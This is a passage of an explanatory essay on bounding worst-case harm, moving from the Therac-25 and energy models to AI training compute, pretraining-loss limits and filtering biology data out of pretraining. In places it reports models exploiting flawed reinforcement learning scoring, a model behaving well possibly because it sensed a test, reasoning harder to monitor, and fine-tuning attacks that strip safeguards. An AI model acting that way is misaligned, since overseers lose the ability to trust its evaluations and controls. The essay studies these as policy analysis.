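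Engineers respond by moving the boundary outward until it encloses everything the system could set off. This is practical at a depot, where someone can walk around the fence and count the tanks, but much harder when nobody can list what the system might reach.

### Hazards that multiply

Haddon extended his list of countermeasures to germs, but the amount of germs present does not set a ceiling on the harm, because germs multiply. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to about a thousand new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. An outbreak that starts with ten cases instead of one reaches the same totals only a little over three rounds sooner.

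The effect on the final total is even smaller. In the standard textbook model of an epidemic, people mix freely and those who recover are immune. If this disease takes hold from one case in a town of a million people with no immunity, about 797,000 of them will catch it. Starting with 1,000 cases raises the total by only about 340. The size of the outbreak depends on how easily the disease spreads and how many people can catch it, and weighing the virus in a laboratory's freezer measures neither.

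A process that multiplies can still have a ceiling. Neutrons multiply in a nuclear bomb, but each fission uses up fuel, and the builders know how much fuel they put in. A virus multiplies by infecting people, who aren't part of the laboratory's inventory. Counting them would set the ceiling at the whole population, which is correct but doesn't help anyone decide how to run the laboratory.

### Therac-25

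The worst case for a machine controlled by software can sometimes be calculated, even though software can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is an example. The textbook appendix *Medical Devices* recounts how it massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. Faulty software was a central cause.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. For electron treatment, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. For X-rays, a beam with about 100 times the current struck a metal target, and a cone-shaped filter absorbed much of the resulting radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had replaced many of the usual hardware interlocks with software checks.

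On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake, and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains that one part of the program could miss a correction made this quickly and leave the beam at its X-ray settings, while another part moved the turntable to the electron position. The prescribed dose was 180 rads (one rad is 0.01 joules of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue). Later simulations indicated that the patient, who died five months later, had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second. The display showed an underdose, so the operator pressed the key to continue.

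AECL had analyzed the machine's safety in 1983 by working through possible causes of an accident. It left out programming errors, on the grounds that testing had reduced them, and put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number.

A ceiling based on the beam needs no such number. The accelerator had a maximum current and a maximum electron energy whatever the program did, and it stood in a shielded room with one patient, so no software error could have made it irradiate the whole hospital. But the ceiling was far above a lethal dose, so it did not protect the patient.

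A weaker accelerator would have lowered the maximum possible dose. If the beam could have carried only the current that electron treatment requires, about a hundredth as much, the same error over the same fraction of a second would have delivered roughly 165 to 250 rads, close to the prescribed dose. But a machine that weak could not have produced useful X-rays. AECL combined both treatments in one machine, which customers liked, but this put a lethal current under the program's control.

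The older Therac-20 also combined them. Leveson and Turner describe how a physicist in Chicago found the same programming error in it. Whenever a new class of students practised on the machine, their unusual edits to the settings blew its fuses. Separate protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance. The circuits did not reduce the energy available, but they were a barrier that worked without the software.

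The Tyler accident also shows why the conversion factor matters. A dose of 25,000 rads is 250 joules per kilogram. The beam struck an area about a centimetre across, so if it went ten centimetres deep, it passed through less than ten grams of tissue and deposited about two joules there. A walking person has about 80 joules of kinetic energy. An engineer who used the same conversion factor for both would have judged the beam harmless.

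### What energy models leave out

In *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, Leveson (2004) later criticized traditional accident models more broadly. She argues that they concentrate on failures within a fixed design and on simple chains of cause and effect. They therefore deal poorly with software errors, complicated human decisions and organizational influences. They also miss what the sociologist Charles Perrow called system accidents, which arise from interactions between components rather than the failure of any one component.

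The Therac-25 fits this criticism well. No component at Tyler had to break for the overdose to happen. Tracing the energy would show a beam reaching a patient, but it would not explain why AECL left programming errors out of its analysis, or why its staff told the hospital they knew of no other overdoses when the company had good reason to know of some.

Critics also object that people increasingly depend on information, and that losing or corrupting it can cause serious harm without any dangerous release of energy. Deleting the only copy of a ten-year medical study does great damage with a few keystrokes. So does publishing the names of secret informants, although any physical injury comes later and from somebody else.

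Defenders have a good answer to the first criticism. Haddon never meant his model to explain why people make mistakes, and MORT has a separate chart for examining the organization. Leaving out the causes is an advantage for someone who wants an upper bound. The Therac-20 supports the defenders, because its circuits worked against an error that nobody had yet found.

Defenders of energy models have a weaker answer on information. They can correctly say that energy still causes the injuries when a false altitude reading leads an aircraft into a mountain, but a joule limit on the instrument that gave the reading would not limit the crash. Their defence doesn't work for a lost archive or an emptied bank account, and limiting that kind of harm requires a different quantity.

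### The price of a tight ceiling

The strict ceiling for Buncefield was safe but very loose. More careful analysis can often tighten a ceiling, but Morse, Kerrison and Eder (2018) proved in *On the limitations of analysing worst-case dynamic energy of processing* that no efficient method can do this reliably for one kind of energy calculation.

One study examined how much energy a small processor can use while it runs a program, which matters to anyone designing a sensor that has to last for years on one battery. Energy use depends partly on the data, because a processor uses energy whenever it switches a bit between 0 and 1. On the chip tested, one idle core drew 164 milliwatts. The most demanding instruction added as much as 123 milliwatts, and more than two-thirds of that increase depended on the data it was processing.

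An engineer can easily calculate a safe ceiling by assuming that every instruction uses the most energy it can, which on this chip means 287 milliwatts for as long as the program runs. This ceiling is too high for most programs, because the numbers that make one instruction use a lot of energy often make the next one use little. To find the true maximum, the engineer has to find the input that causes the most switching over the whole program.

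Morse and colleagues showed that finding the input that makes a program use the most energy is as hard as a well-known logic puzzle. The puzzle is a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false," and the task is to satisfy as many as possible at once. Their method turns any such puzzle into a program that switches two extra bits for each condition satisfied and otherwise always switches the same number. The input that uses the most energy is then the best solution to the puzzle. Such problems are called NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

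An approximate answer is no easier to guarantee. The proof uses a program that checks whether its input satisfies every condition in a puzzle. If it does, the program switches every bit at each of a long series of steps. If not, it switches nothing during those steps. The program's maximum energy use is therefore high if the puzzle has a complete solution and much lower if it has none. A method that always estimated the maximum to within a factor of two would reveal whether the puzzle has a complete solution. Lengthening the series of steps rules out any other fixed factor in the same way.

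The proof applies to methods that must work for every program. An engineer may still find a tight and safe limit for one simple program, for example by showing that a variable never goes above ten. A loose limit may also be tolerable in practice, since changing the inputs of two test programs varied their energy use by no more than 7 percent on this chip. Morse and colleagues suggest using statistics instead, such as the level a program exceeds only 1 percent of the time. Many designers would find that figure more useful, but it is a probability estimate, so a program can still exceed it.

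### The five tests

A bounding quantity has to avoid all of these problems, which gives five tests.

1. It must be known beforehand. Someone can measure the quantity, or fix a maximum for it, before the system is able to do harm. A bomb's fuel can pass this test, but its yield cannot, because nobody can measure the yield until the bomb has exploded.
2. It must be completely counted. The count includes every source that the system can release or set off, and it leaves out a source only if there is proof that the source cannot contribute. The grill's propane and the other tanks at Buncefield show what happens otherwise.
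3. It must be unable to grow unseen. After the measurement, the quantity can increase only by routes that someone has identified and limited. Tank 912 failed this test when its gauge stuck, and a virus fails it by multiplying.
4. It must have a known conversion factor. There is a finite figure for the most harm that one unit can do, and it holds for every way the system can fail. The figure for petrol vapour in the open did not hold once the flame reached the trees.
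5. It must give a ceiling low enough to be useful. The ceiling rules out some harm that the people making the decision would otherwise have to plan for.

If a quantity fails any of the first four tests, the real harm can exceed the ceiling. A quantity that fails only the test of usefulness gives a correct ceiling that changes nobody's decision. The last two tests often conflict. Engineers can make a conversion factor safe by assuming that every joule does as much harm as it could, as in the strict calculation for Buncefield, but this may raise the ceiling too high to be useful.

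How stored energy scores on the five tests depends on the system. The table compares the charged capacitor from the earlier calculation, now disconnected from its charger, with a petrol depot supplied by a pipeline.

| Test | Disconnected capacitor | Petrol depot with a pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | Pass. It holds at most about 120 joules. | Pass. The size of the tanks sets a maximum for what they hold. |
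| Completely counted | Pass, if a shock or spark can set off nothing nearby. | Pass only if the count includes every tank and anything else that an explosion could set off. |
| Unable to grow unseen | Pass. No energy can enter. | Fail, unless something limits the pipeline's flow even when the gauge is wrong. |
| Known conversion factor | Pass, if the factor assumes the most dangerous path through the body. | Pass only if the factor assumes that all the fuel detonates. |
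| Low enough to be useful | Pass. It can kill someone who touches it but cannot destroy the building. | Doubtful. A single 300-tonne spill already gives 1.2 psi at 2.3 kilometres. |

Stored energy does best on the test of growth. Once engineers cut off the supply, conservation of energy ensures that the amount cannot rise, so nobody has to monitor it. A quantity without a conservation law needs another guarantee, such as a physical limit on supply or a count that nobody can bypass. Stored energy is weaker on the conversion factor. Conservation doesn't provide this factor, so engineers have to get it from experiments and past accidents. For each new system, they also have to judge whether that evidence covers the worst that could happen.

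## Testing training compute and prediction loss

Training compute resembles stored energy more closely than anything else about an AI system. Computers carry out a definite number of operations, somebody has to pay for them, and a developer can work out the total for a planned run months before the model exists. A common estimate for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

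For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to predict the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds to this. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so 25,000 of them would take about four months to do 10²⁶ operations.

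### What the legal thresholds are for

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can contest this, but otherwise must test the model, reduce any serious risks to society, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes that figure as the main trigger for safety duties in both states.

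The preamble to the AI Act calls training compute one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities and says that the threshold should change as algorithms and hardware improve. Such a threshold is practical because a developer can tell officials how much compute the training will take before there is a model to test. Runs of this size are also so expensive that the rules leave out nearly every university and small company. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if other evidence points to unusual capabilities.

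The threshold is a first filter, much like the Pacific Northwest laboratory's approval limit for pressure systems. A filter can be useful even if it lets some dangerous models through. A worst-case bound would have to guarantee that no model below the threshold can do more than a known amount of harm.

### More capability from the same compute

Developers keep getting more out of each training operation by improving the data, the model design and the training procedure, whereas the amount of work a joule can do is fixed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks this progress, describes it as greater software efficiency, meaning that a developer can reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers often multiply the physical compute by an efficiency factor to get "effective compute". If the factor triples every year, then two years after a law takes effect, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves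 what would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the law began.

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that some took much less, and that the models below 10²⁶ included ones that had advanced the frontier. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most". Even so, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP misses models that were at the frontier when they came out. McCandlish also said that relying on this threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share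 models, outside the rules.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, expects the gap to widen. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he suggests that as AI makes research more productive, a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments and for producing training data. Much of that computation falls outside any one model's training run.

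Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. If efficiency triples every year, a tenfold reduction makes up for about two years of progress. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. A company is more credible when it asks for a rule that would burden it. But if McCandlish is right about efficiency, two companies can get quite different capabilities from the same number of operations, even in the same year.

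A developer can also benefit from someone else's compute through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". Training a student with 20 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. The preamble to the AI Act also counts the compute used to generate the training data, which adds about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for a teacher with 100 billion parameters. The total is about a thirtieth of the EU threshold, even if training the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP. The student usually remains weaker than its teacher, but the size of the gap can't be inferred from the amount of compute.

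Starting from a finished model takes even less compute, because some companies publish their models' parameters and copying them requires no training. SB 53 sensibly counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. However, whoever does the later training may not know how much compute the original run used, because leading developers usually keep that figure secret. Outsiders have to guess it. Nesov had estimated that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but had to consider a figure a quarter as large after McCandlish's statement.

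The unit of training compute is also imprecise, because calculations with 8-bit and 16-bit numbers each count as one operation. By Nesov's figures, Nvidia's Rubin chips run 8-bit operations 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones. The same chips running for the same number of days could therefore perform a total number of operations above or below a threshold, depending on which format they used.

### How to measure prediction loss

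Pretraining loss avoids part of this difficulty because it measures the result of training instead of the compute used. If a better algorithm makes a model predict text better, the loss goes down even if the developer used little compute.

To calculate prediction loss, a tester takes text the model has not seen and records the probability the model gave to each token that came next. Suppose the probabilities for four tokens were 0.5, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 0.22, 2.30 and 0.11, and the average of these, 0.83, is the loss, or log-perplexity. The perplexity is *e*^0.83, or about 2.3, which means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among 2.3 equally likely tokens. Most of the loss comes from the token with a probability of 0.1. If the model had given that token a probability of 0.2, the loss would have been 0.66.

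On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the prediction losses of the company's models in an essay called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. OpenAI had measured them on internal code that it had kept out of training. 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案* (2026) lists all 14 values. They fall from 0.986 for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and to 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 in four and a half years.

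The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the unreleased model is only 0.029 per token, but over 1,000 tokens of similar code it adds up to 29. The unreleased model therefore gives the correct text about *e*^29, or four trillion, times the probability that Astra does. This calculation shows how much better the unreleased model predicts code, but not what else it can do as a result.

### Pachocki's common limits

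Pachocki argues that most of a model's abilities come from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning then draws them out. On this view, loss should remain informative for longer than ordinary tests, which go out of date. Today's tests would show almost nothing about GPT-2 or GPT-3, and by the time of GPT-4, models had nearly solved the tests used in those earlier models' day. Loss might also help developers anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test, and they can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

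Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, in a passage that Davidmanheim (2026) quotes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. OpenAI's models have not reached this range of loss, and Pachocki does not know what the capabilities will be. Pachocki wants the leading developers to agree, before anyone uses such a model, on how to evaluate it, how to attack the safety case for it, and what to disclose. Pachocki also proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a stated milestone.

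One possible milestone is a replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI reported in November that models with lower loss can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. If so, falling loss makes models both more capable and harder to monitor, which is a good reason to tie the limit to loss.

Pachocki's forecast of new abilities rests on less evidence, a single observation made after the fact. OpenAI's attempts to solve open mathematical problems began to produce breakthroughs after it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a reaction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who noted that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

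Pachocki concedes four problems:

- Different companies' losses are hard to compare.
- A loss figure doesn't point to any particular danger that a developer could test for and fix.
- Loss does not account for advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go, since some of any text is unpredictable.

The essay also leaves out the value of the first limit, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that crossed it.

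### A trend that broke in 2026

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published losses, leaving out the unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the newer rate, the loss would take about two and a half months to fall from 0.732 to 0.70.

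The break may have a fairly ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had spare computing power to use. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up and need not continue. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

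Anthropic's losses give this some support. They fell by about 0.018 a year from March 2023 (0.313) to February 2025 (0.279), and by about 0.043 a year from Mythos Preview in April 2026 (0.250) to an unreleased model in November (0.225). That is a speed-up by a factor of two or three instead of seven. The measurement could also explain part of OpenAI's break. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised that possibility, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

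General capability did not speed up in the same way, which complicates the search for a bounding quantity. METR found no comparable acceleration during 2026 in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI computes from the results of many benchmarks. The Techkoll article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens.

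In 2024 capability rose faster while loss stayed almost flat, the reverse of the mismatch in 2026, when loss fell faster but the ECI kept to its trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, at about the time that developers turned to reinforcement learning and to models that reason at length. OpenAI's loss fell only from 0.913 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.893 for GPT-5 in August 2025.

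### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan answered Pachocki on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's prediction losses for the first time. Kaplan considers loss useful for research because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but has three objections to using it as a limit.

The most obvious limitation of prediction loss is that it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table compares loss with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, using figures reported by 机器之心.

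| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 22 points. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. The three Claude models gained more than ten points with no visible change in loss.

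The two companies' losses come from different datasets, so they are comparable only within each company. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* adds that, for the index scores, Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public ones. This difference affects comparisons between Claude and GPT more than it affects the rise from GPT-4o to o3.

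Over longer periods, capability does rise as loss falls. Between Fable 5 in June 2026 and Anthropic's strongest unreleased model in November, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the AECI rose from 169.9 to 186.3. This relationship is good enough for a forecast, but a bound requires it to hold for every model, and it doesn't hold even among these recent ones. An unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower AECI (175.8 against 177.4).

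Kaplan also objects that developers could easily make their losses look worse than they are. They could change how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training goal, or train the model to produce text in some way other than one token at a time. They could also format the test data slightly differently from the training data. None of this has to weaken the model that customers eventually use, and customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. A company that wanted a lower ECI score would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch that.

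The remaining objection is that a cap on pretraining could push developers toward a more dangerous kind of training. Kaplan expects them to train smaller, cheaper models with much more reinforcement learning, perhaps slipping ordinary next-token training into that stage. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and intense training can teach a model to exploit a flaw in the scoring of even one. Some of the company's recent alignment incidents involved faulty tasks of this kind.

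To support the claim that stronger pretrained models learn good behavior more readily, Kaplan reports scores from an automated audit of four Claude models that went through the same later training. Lower scores mean less misaligned behavior. Haiku 5.5, the smallest, scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79, and Fable 5.2, the largest, scored 2.67. The order fits the claim, but Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because of the test. Kaplan acknowledges that four models from one company can't settle the question.

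Some evidence also supports Pachocki. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less readable, and Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan replies that monitoring models can improve too. Each company has identified a real danger in a different stage of training, but neither has shown that the one it identified is larger.

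### Tokenizers and gaming

Anthropic's losses are about a third the size of OpenAI's, but this ratio doesn't measure the relative quality of their models, because the companies used different test data and different tokenizers (the software that divides text into tokens). Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word. Shorter tokens are easier to predict, so the average loss per token is lower.

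For example, two models with different tokenizers might predict the same 1,000-character passage. The first model's tokenizer divides it into 250 tokens, and the model's average loss is 0.80 per token. The second model's tokenizer divides it into 400 tokens, and the model's average loss is 0.50. Both models have a total loss of 200, so they predict the passage equally well. But a limit on models with a loss below 0.70 per token would apply to the second model and not the first.

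Dividing the total by the number of characters solves this, since both models then score 0.20. Several OpenAI employees quickly answered that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim's complaint is partly that other companies shouldn't have to explain why a common rule needs correcting before it treats them equally. Changing tokenizers can also distort one company's record over time. OpenAI did this between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its published series may not correct for it.

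The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI development, thinks a reasonable third party could assemble a shared test set without much trouble. It worries more about cheating. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its loss is infinite if a Z appears in the test. The model would easily pass a rule that restricts only models with low losses.

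An auditor would notice a missing letter. Someone competent would have to read the training code and data to catch subtler tricks, and might have to train the model further to uncover hidden abilities. Some cases would be hard to call cheating. A company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, and either could raise its ordinary loss.

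Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support the proposal. They argue that a temporary delay is worth having, that developers could amend the standard as problems appeared, and that a rule about pretraining could lead to rules about the rest of training. But they think other ways of slowing development would be better. They also find it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap.

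### Slowing development and bounding a system

The argument between Pachocki and Kaplan is about pacing, which means slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. A pacing rule can succeed without covering every model. If a limit on loss delayed nine out of ten dangerous models by six months, it would gain useful time even if developers used reinforcement learning to get around it for the other one. But this doesn't help someone set a worst-case bound for a particular system, because the limit may fail for that system.

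Pacing rules also have a problem that bounds don't. If companies stop training stronger models but continue their research, they build up unused discoveries, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. If somebody then steals the discoveries, or breaks or relaxes the agreement, progress can jump most of the way back to where it would have been without it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well. In a comment under Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman makes a similar argument for limiting AI research, preferably with caps on compute.

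Compute may work better for pacing than for bounding a model. A cap on a company's research compute would cover its experiments as well as its final training run, so it would slow the discovery of better algorithms. The cap would also create an overhang, since the company could quickly move its idle computers back to research. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thinks perplexity is a better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

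Anthropic's disclosure also matters for international agreements that would rely on inspecting large computing centers. backslashN cites Plan A, which would have developers publish their algorithmic advances and assumes that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors would also have to watch smaller clusters, which are easier to hide. Nesov is less worried. He guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that methods discovered since then cut the requirement by a factor of about three, to 10²⁶. Training at that scale would still take 25,000 H100 chips four months. A cluster of 2,500 would need more than three years, unless the methods improve again.

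### The five tests applied

Both quantities are easy to know in advance, and both fail as bounding quantities, mainly because of the conversion factor.

| Test | Training compute | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known beforehand | Pass. The developer decides the amount before the run. | Pass. The developer can measure it during pretraining and stop at a limit. |
| Completely counted | Fail, unless the count includes the training of every teacher and every earlier model. | Fail. It omits reinforcement learning. |
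| Unable to grow unseen | Pass only if the developer logs every run and nobody else has the parameters. | Fail. Next-token training can continue inside the reinforcement learning stage, after the measurement. |
| Known conversion factor | Fail. Better algorithms get more capability from each operation. | Fail. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss and are 15.5 points apart on the AECI. |
| Low enough to be useful | Neither pass nor fail, since there is no ceiling to judge. | Neither pass nor fail, for the same reason. |

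A regulator could fix the count for training compute by requiring developers to report a model's whole ancestry, including its teachers. That rule would be worthwhile, but it would not supply a factor for converting compute into capability. Engineers can calculate the most work that any heat engine, even one nobody has designed, could get from a given amount of heat, but nobody has a comparable result for learning. Epoch AI's trends show how much capability developers have obtained per operation so far, and the next algorithm may yield more.

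Training compute also differs from stored energy because a model doesn't use it up by acting, and no accounting rule can change that. A capacitor loses its charge when it shocks someone, but training compute is a record of work the computers have already finished. After causing harm, a model can cause the same harm again, and its operator can run a thousand copies at once. Even a perfect measure of one model's ability would therefore not bound the total harm unless something else limited how often the model could act and what it could reach.

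## Testing training data, and why generalization breaks the bound

Training compute and pretraining loss measure how much a model has learned overall, while training data might limit which things it can learn. The argument is that a model cannot know what it was never shown. If a developer deletes every document about growing dangerous viruses, the model should be unable to help anyone grow one, however the system fails later. A dataset also looks like an inventory, since the developer can list, search and prune its documents before training. Pruning resembles the first of Haddon's countermeasures, which is to avoid building up the hazard at all.

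A ceiling on energy works because no process creates energy. A ceiling based on data would need a similar law that training cannot create knowledge the data lacks. Information theory has a theorem close to this.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory measures information in bits. The mutual information *I*(*W*; *X*) is the average number of bits by which learning *X* reduces uncertainty about *W*. Let *W* be a fact about the world, *X* a collection of documents influenced by that fact, and *Y* anything that somebody computes from the documents alone, such as a trained model. The data processing inequality states that

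*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *X*)

Processing the data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. Like conservation of energy, this theorem covers every possible process, including training methods nobody has invented yet.

For some facts, this gives a ceiling. Suppose a bank picks a four-digit code at random from 10,000 possibilities, and the training documents reveal only that the code is even. The documents contain one bit of information about the code. The model's best single guess has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being right, no matter how large the model is or how long it trains.

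Most dangerous knowledge isn't random in this way. The method for growing a virus depends on chemistry and biology that affect thousands of other experiments, so the scientific literature may hold a lot of information about the method even if no paper describes it. The inequality doesn't rule out a model extracting all of it. To get a ceiling from the theorem, a developer would have to know how much the remaining documents imply about each dangerous fact, and nobody can calculate that for trillions of tokens.

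The theorem also doesn't account for the work of extracting information. The number 8,633 is the product of exactly one pair of primes, so in the theorem's terms, anyone who has the number already has full information about the primes. Most people would still need a few minutes to find 89 and 97, and factoring a number hundreds of digits long can take an enormous amount of work. A computer that does this work gains a practical ability, even though the amount of information, as the theorem measures it, stays the same.

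### What computation adds

DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games, played against itself for thousands of hours of processor time, and became better than any human player. A filter on its training data could have removed only the rules. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard information theory has trouble explaining what AlphaZero learned. The rules already determine the best move in every position, so the trained program contains almost no new information in the standard sense, although it takes up megabytes and the rules fit on a page.

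Their alternative is a measure called epiplexity, which depends on how much computation an observer can afford. Imagine compressing a dataset *X* by writing a program *P* that predicts it, and then recording whatever the program fails to predict. The average total length in bits is

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

where |*P*| is the length of the program and the second term is the cost of the unpredicted part. Among all programs that run within a time limit, take the one with the smallest total. Its length is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that an observer with that much time can learn. The second term measures what looks random to the same observer.

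Both amounts can grow through computation alone. Finzi and colleagues trained language models on rows of 64 cells, each on or off, that change step by step according to a fixed rule. The models saw a random starting row and had to predict the row 48 steps later. There are only 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted as well as possible, and there was little structure to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress because they couldn't distinguish the results from random ones. Under rule 54, they kept improving throughout training, and the epiplexity was high. All three rules have the same length, so length could not predict how much a model would learn from the results.

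The order of the data also matters. The same researchers trained models on online chess games, with the final position written either after the moves or before them. Both versions contain the same information. The models that saw the final position first had a higher loss, because working backwards is harder, but they learned more structure. After some further training, they were also significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead.

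Finzi and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that the size of the program that generates some data doesn't limit the size of the best model of that data. However, they estimate that if loss keeps following the curves fitted to past training runs, the structure a model can learn from a fixed dataset levels off at an amount that depends on the dataset's size. This ceiling measures the structure in bits and doesn't measure what anyone could do with it.

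Mathematics provides the clearest examples of results that training data imply but no document states. Many unproved statements follow from axioms in ordinary textbooks. Finzi and colleagues note that mathematicians can derive new knowledge from axioms by reasoning alone. Models can do this too. OpenAI's models have begun to solve open problems, and they cannot have copied the solutions from training documents, because nobody had found them. Filtering the training data could rule out such solutions only by removing a large part of mathematics.

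### Filtering dangerous biology out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the common-sense argument by training language models from scratch with and without text related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. They measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about related but fairly harmless facts, such as which mutations appeared when a flu virus spread through the air between mammals.

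Their filter had two stages. A program searched the text for terms that another language model had collected from 24,453 biology documents. If a text contained at least two of these terms, the program passed it to a classifier, which judged whether the text was about the unwanted subject. In the stricter version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted everything the program had flagged, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The two-stage filter increased training computation by less than 1 percent.

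Always picking the longest answer on the original test would score 46 percent, while random guessing scores 25 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

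The effect of filtering was fairly durable. A few hundred steps of further training are usually enough for attackers to undo safeguards that a developer adds after pretraining, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed.

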